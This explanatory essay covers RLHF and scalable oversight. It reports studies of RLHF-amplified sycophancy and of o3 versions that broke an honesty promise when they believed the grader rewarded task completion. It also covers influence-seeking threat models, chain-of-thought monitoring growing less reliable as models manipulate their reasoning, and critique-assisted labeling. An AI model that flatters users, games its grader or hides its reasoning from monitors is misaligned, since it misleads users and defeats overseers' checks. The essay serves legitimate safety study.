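Sycophancy, a model's habit of telling people what pleases them, is a simpler way to win approval. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when RLHF makes it worse. Leaving aside InstructGPT's pretraining term, the model that best balances the reward $r$ against the KL penalty is

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

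Training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its score, and a smaller penalty $\beta$ makes the effect stronger. Suppose a user states a false belief, the starting model agrees with it 30% of the time, and the reward model scores agreeing answers half a point higher than answers that correct the user. The ideal trained model then agrees 41% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 76% of the time with $\beta = 0.25$.

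When optimization is weak, sycophancy increases if answers that agree with the user earn a higher average reward than answers that correct them. Strong optimization can increase it even when correcting answers have the higher average, because a few agreeing answers with very high scores can outweigh the rest. The increase is smaller when the starting model almost always gives the same kind of answer, since training then has few alternatives to reinforce.

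The bias in the reward comes from the people who compare answers. A labeler may prefer the more supportive reply, or may share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared mistakes are the worst problem when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. If so, InstructGPT's labelers were less prone to this bias than chatbot users who rate replies to their own prompts, because the labelers mostly judged answers to strangers' prompts.

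To see how common the bias is, Shapira and colleagues added a user's wrong suggestion to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. On those prompts, picking the highest-scoring answer from larger batches made the chosen answer sycophantic more often. On the rest, it made the chosen answer more truthful.

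In 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI attributed such regressions to giving too much weight to short-term signs of what people preferred, and Shapira and colleagues therefore cite the company's accounts as consistent with their theory.

They propose subtracting just enough reward from agreeing answers to cancel their advantage, which would be half a point in the example above. They prove that this changes the trained model as little as possible while keeping sycophancy from rising, but they have not tested it in training. The method also requires software that can recognize when a user's belief is false and when an answer endorses it. People often imply their views without stating them, and a model under training could learn to exploit the software's errors.

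### Models that learn what the grader wants

A model can give sycophantic answers without representing anything about how it is graded. It might instead learn to work out what the grader rewards and aim for that, which researchers call reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves identically to a well-aligned one, so developers cannot distinguish them with ordinary tests.

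In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated what the grader rewards from what OpenAI's leadership values by changing what a model believed about each. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and the leadership values honesty. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. They then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

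The researchers tried this on versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning. The early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 24% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the late version, the rates were 87% and 9%. In tests with harmless choices of coding style, such as which quotation marks to use, the model also increasingly sided with the grader over users or developers as training progressed.

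These results bear only indirectly on InstructGPT. The grader in the documents was an automated scorer, not a person, and the o3 versions had received no safety training. Reward-seeking can also vary between settings, so a model might show it in coding tasks but not in conversation. The experiment does show that good behavior under grading can depend on what the model believes about the grader. The late version was honest 91% of the time when it believed honesty would be rewarded.

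Christiano, who proposed the InstructGPT project, had described a more dangerous version of this failure in the essay *What failure looks like* (2019). Christiano warned that training could produce systems that seek influence, and that they would behave well as long as doing so helped them gain it. The o3 results also show good behavior that depends on incentives. But the test does not show whether a model pursues a high score for its own sake or as a means to something else, nor does it show that a model would try to take power or could succeed.

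### The case for keeping human feedback

The best defense of feedback training is that its faults come mainly from the judgments, so better judgments should produce better models. Wen and colleagues found direct evidence for this when they rewarded their models for answers that were actually correct. The models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often. The sycophancy experiments also support this defense, since optimization made answers more truthful wherever the reward model favored correction. Approval is a useful target where people can recognize a good answer, and AI tools might help them recognize more.

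In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), now OpenAI's chief scientist, credits RLHF as key to training early AI assistants. Developers now usually have an AI check a model's actions against a written specification or a model of people's preferences, and reward those actions accordingly. Pachocki considers this very effective in the average case but brittle in situations that training did not cover. In a recent incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents kept to a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that violated the spirit of their training.

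Better judgments help less with reward-seeking, because a model that seeks a high score will also behave well under an accurate grader but may behave differently when it predicts that nobody is grading. For this reason, OpenAI tries not to reward or punish the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Training then gives the model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in that reasoning, and people can check it for warning signs. Pachocki reports that this safeguard is becoming less reliable, partly because newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down.

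## Helping people judge work they cannot check alone

Ouyang expected the labeler's job to get harder as models improved. For example, a labeler might not be able to tell whether a model's code review is any good. Ouyang told Arize AI that models would also become good at so many kinds of work that it would be hard to judge them all. Ouyang wanted to build AI systems that help people evaluate other AI systems.

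Scalable oversight is the problem of giving a model good feedback on tasks that people find hard to evaluate. A model rewarded for something easier to measure, such as how often a summary's words relate to the topic, can score well and still write a bad summary. Ouyang co-wrote two papers that kept human judgment as the standard and tried to make the judging easier.

Both depend on a person being able to check one part of a piece of work, or one criticism of it, even when they cannot check the whole. Finding a bug in a long program can take hours, but confirming it is much quicker if somebody points to the line and explains what goes wrong there. Saunders and colleagues call this a key assumption, and it is weaker for some tasks than for others.

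### Summarizing a book in pieces

Wu and colleagues tested the premise on whole books, most of them novels. A labeler took more than twelve hours to read one and over an hour more to summarize it. They used task decomposition, splitting a hard task into smaller ones that people can do or check. Each small task took a labeler less than a fiftieth as long as reading and summarizing a whole book.

The software cut each book into passages of about 600 tokens, roughly 200 for the average book, and the model summarized each one. The software then joined ten to thirteen of these summaries into a new text for the model to summarize, and repeated the process until one summary covered the whole book. The researchers aimed to shrink the text by a factor of five to ten each round. At a factor of ten, a 100,000-word book would become 10,000 words, then 1,000, then 100. The model was also given its summaries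 of earlier parts as context.

One version of GPT-3, trained on labelers' demonstrations and comparisons, wrote the summaries at every level. Labelers judged each summary only against the text that the model had received. At the higher levels, that text consisted of other summaries. Labelers could therefore judge a summary of several chapters in minutes without reading the chapters, but they had to trust that the lower-level summaries were accurate.

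For the final test, the researchers chose the 40 most popular books of 2020 on the website Goodreads, which were too recent to be in GPT-3's training data. This mattered because the model drew on its training data. When they changed the characters' names in a Harry Potter book, the model still replaced "you-know-who" with "Voldemort".

Two labelers read each of the 40 books, wrote their own summaries, and rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and over 15% scored 5, but on average they scored well below the human summaries. The model often confused characters or listed events without conveying what the story was about. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* left out that he had been president.

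### What the labelers' time bought

The project also tested training on labelers' rankings against training on good summaries by the same labelers, which the 2020 work on Reddit posts lacked the resources for. A labeler spent about 2.5 minutes reading a passage, then 4 minutes writing a summary or 1.5 minutes comparing two. Including the reading, a written summary therefore took 6.5 minutes and a single comparison took 4. Labelers usually made three comparisons after each reading, which should have cut the time per comparison to $2.5/3 + 1.5 \approx 2.3$ minutes. In practice it was 1.8 minutes, more than three times faster than writing a summary.

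Comparisons were also more useful once the model could write a passable summary. In tests with a 6-billion-parameter model, 5,000 demonstrations plus 5,000 comparisons worked about as well as 10,000 demonstrations, and 10,000 of each clearly beat 20,000 demonstrations.

Training on feedback from the upper levels of the tree gave disappointing results. Wu and colleagues first trained the model only on the opening passages of books and on the single summary that combined them. That model summarized whole books about as well as one trained on every level. When they trained their largest model on more data from the full tree, it became noticeably worse.

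The first result is encouraging, because the model had learned to summarize summaries it had never had feedback on. But feedback on the upper levels, which decomposition was supposed to make useful, brought no measurable gain. One possible reason is that mistakes accumulate. Labelers agreed with one another less when the summaries they worked from were incoherent, so their feedback was least reliable near the top. Wu and colleagues had no good explanation for the final drop and could not rule out a bug in their code.

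### What a passage does not show

In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he is asking for a dance, but the model was given only the passage and wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage". A labeler could easily have checked that summary against the same passage, but would have had little reason to object.

Mysteries are harder to summarize because a detail in chapter two may matter only because of what the detective reveals in chapter thirty. A summary of chapter two that seems good on its own would leave that detail out. Wu and colleagues give the similar example of love or resentment that builds slowly, where each sign is too small for a chapter summary even though the feeling is a main theme of the book.

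A small experiment on answering questions about books and film scripts shows how much information the lower levels of summarizing can lose. The model normally summarized without knowing the questions, and the researchers could answer only 10 of 100 correctly from the final summaries. When they gave the model the question at every step, they could answer 29, but they had to process the whole text again for each question.

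Wu and colleagues considered letting labelers consult the original text when the summaries seemed confused, which could have caught some of these errors. They chose the simpler design partly because their models could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time. Many newer models can take in a whole novel at once, so developers using them no longer have to split the book to make it fit, but a person checking the summary still needs twelve hours to read the book.

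Other tasks may not divide as neatly as a book. Wu and colleagues illustrated decomposition with the task of writing a report on climate change interventions, which a person might split into questions such as how effective it is to reduce food waste. A year later, Saunders and colleagues used climate change to show how the method could fail. Asking how to solve climate change may raise hard economic questions, which may in turn depend on predictions about its effects, so splitting the task can lead back to a question as hard as the original.

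### Supervising the steps

Ouyang also told Arize AI that OpenAI was interested in supervising a model's process as well as its outcome. A developer might break a big task into parts and understand some of them better than the whole. Ouyang cited the research group Ought, which had built an assistant for reviewing academic literature this way. Ouyang had seen the idea used to build programs around language models and was curious how it might apply to training.

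The book project had already done something similar. Its reinforcement learning rewarded each summary separately, and no reward passed from one level to another. The model therefore got no reward for writing a passage summary that made the final summary more impressive. This removed one incentive to distort the early steps, but it also meant the model got no reward for keeping a clue that became important later.

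Judging the steps can give the model a different incentive, which is to write steps that look good to the judge. OpenAI avoids rewarding or punishing a model's written reasoning for a similar reason. Process supervision is safest when the final output depends on the steps, as it did with the passage summaries, and a person can check the steps against something other than what the model says.

### Asking a model to find the flaws

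Saunders and colleagues kept the task in one piece and trained a model to criticize the answers. The task was to summarize one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. One story, about a quiet king who did all the work himself, ended by thanking "Minecraft Steve". The summary placed it in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the summary should mention the video game setting. A reader who knows the game can confirm this in seconds, but might have missed it when skimming the story.

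The researchers used only supervised fine-tuning to train these models on critiques that labelers wrote of model answers. Each model also learned to write answers, predict whether an answer had a flaw, judge whether a critique was helpful, and use a critique to revise an answer.

In the main experiment, labelers wrote as many criticisms of a summary as they could. Some worked alone, while others also saw up to eight critiques from the model, ranked by how helpful the model predicted they would be, and could adopt or edit them. The summaries came from the model, from people trying to write good ones, or from people who had deliberately included a subtle flaw.

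With help, the labelers found something wrong with 78% of the model's own summaries, up from 54% unaided, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. These results could mean only that people accept criticisms when a computer offers them. The deliberately misleading summaries were a better test because their writers had recorded what was wrong.

Labelers found the planted flaws 45% of the time with help and 27% without it. The people who wrote the misleading summaries also judged whether the labelers' other criticisms were valid. They accepted 71% of those made with help and 73% of those made without it, so the extra criticisms were about as sound as the rest.

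This is good evidence that imperfect critiques can help, though people still missed more than half of the planted flaws. It is weaker evidence that critiques help with work people cannot check at all, because labelers could judge these summaries themselves in about ten minutes, and most of the additional criticisms were about minor faults. Saunders and colleagues therefore call the results a proof of concept.

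Training by imitation may also have made the critic safer than a stronger one would be. Saunders and colleagues note that their model was unlikely to write a critique that no labeler would have written. Reinforcement learning could produce better critiques, but if the reward were people's approval, the critic could learn to be persuasive, much as other models trained on approval have learned to defend wrong answers.

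### Telling that an answer is flawed and saying why

A critic is useful only if it can explain the problems it detects. To measure this, Saunders and colleagues compared how well the same model could write answers (generation), tell good answers from flawed ones (discrimination), and describe the flaws (critique).

The model writes two answers to a question. $G$ is the average quality of an answer picked at random, and $D$ is the average quality when the model picks the answer it considers less likely to be flawed. $C$ is the average quality when the model critiques each answer, a person judges how serious and valid the criticisms are, and the answer with the less serious flaw is picked.

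One way to score quality is to have people compare the chosen answer with one of the two taken at random, counting a tie as half a win. Picking at random scores 50%. Always picking the better answer scores 75%, because half the time the chosen answer is compared with itself and otherwise it wins:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 1 = \tfrac{3}{4}.$$

The important quantity is $D - C$, which is positive when the model can tell that an answer is worse but does not give a person the reason. It was positive for the summaries and stayed about the same from the smallest model to the largest. Across four artificial tasks, the gap showed no consistent trend with model size. It was positive for a type of logic puzzle and negative for addition and reading comprehension. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to fault,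 but their ability to spot flaws seems to have improved just as fast.

A positive gap does not prove that the model has found a specific flaw and not reported it. The model might mark an answer down only because its style matches that of a labeler whose answers often have flaws. Either way, a person has to take the model's verdict on trust unless it comes with a reason they can check.

### From summaries to code and research

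OpenAI later applied critiques to code, the kind of work Ouyang had worried about. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train critic models on code in which contractors had planted bugs. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the models' comments to those of human reviewers 63% of the time. The models also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors working with a critic model made fewer of these false reports than the model did alone, and caught about as many real bugs.

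By 2025, AI code review was a product. *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) describes an OpenAI model that reviews proposed changes to software, reads the surrounding code and runs tests to check whether a change works. OpenAI evaluated the reviews by asking experienced engineers whether the comments were correct and important, a judgment Ouyang had doubted an ordinary contractor could make. Using expert graders is one way to address that problem. Running tests is another, because a failed test is evidence that does not depend on how convincing the review sounds.

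Research proposals are harder to judge, because nobody can run a test on an idea before doing the work. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how often models agree with experienced AI safety researchers about which of two proposals is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and the researchers scored them from 1 to 5. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers felt confident and the scores differed by at least two points.

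The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Almost all the models were statistically hard to distinguish from guessing. Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different questions, which implies that it did badly on the few pairs whose proposals addressed the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that on those few pairs models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers the question.

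Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, even though they were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so the test can't rank the models reliably.

The human judgments in TASTE are just as relevant to scalable oversight. Estimated agreement between researchers was only 53% before discussion. It rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues used post-discussion scores and kept only those given with strong confidence. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and a model that judges proposals at near chance may not be able to settle those. Others arose because one researcher had misread a proposal, and a critic could point out the misreading without knowing which proposal was better.
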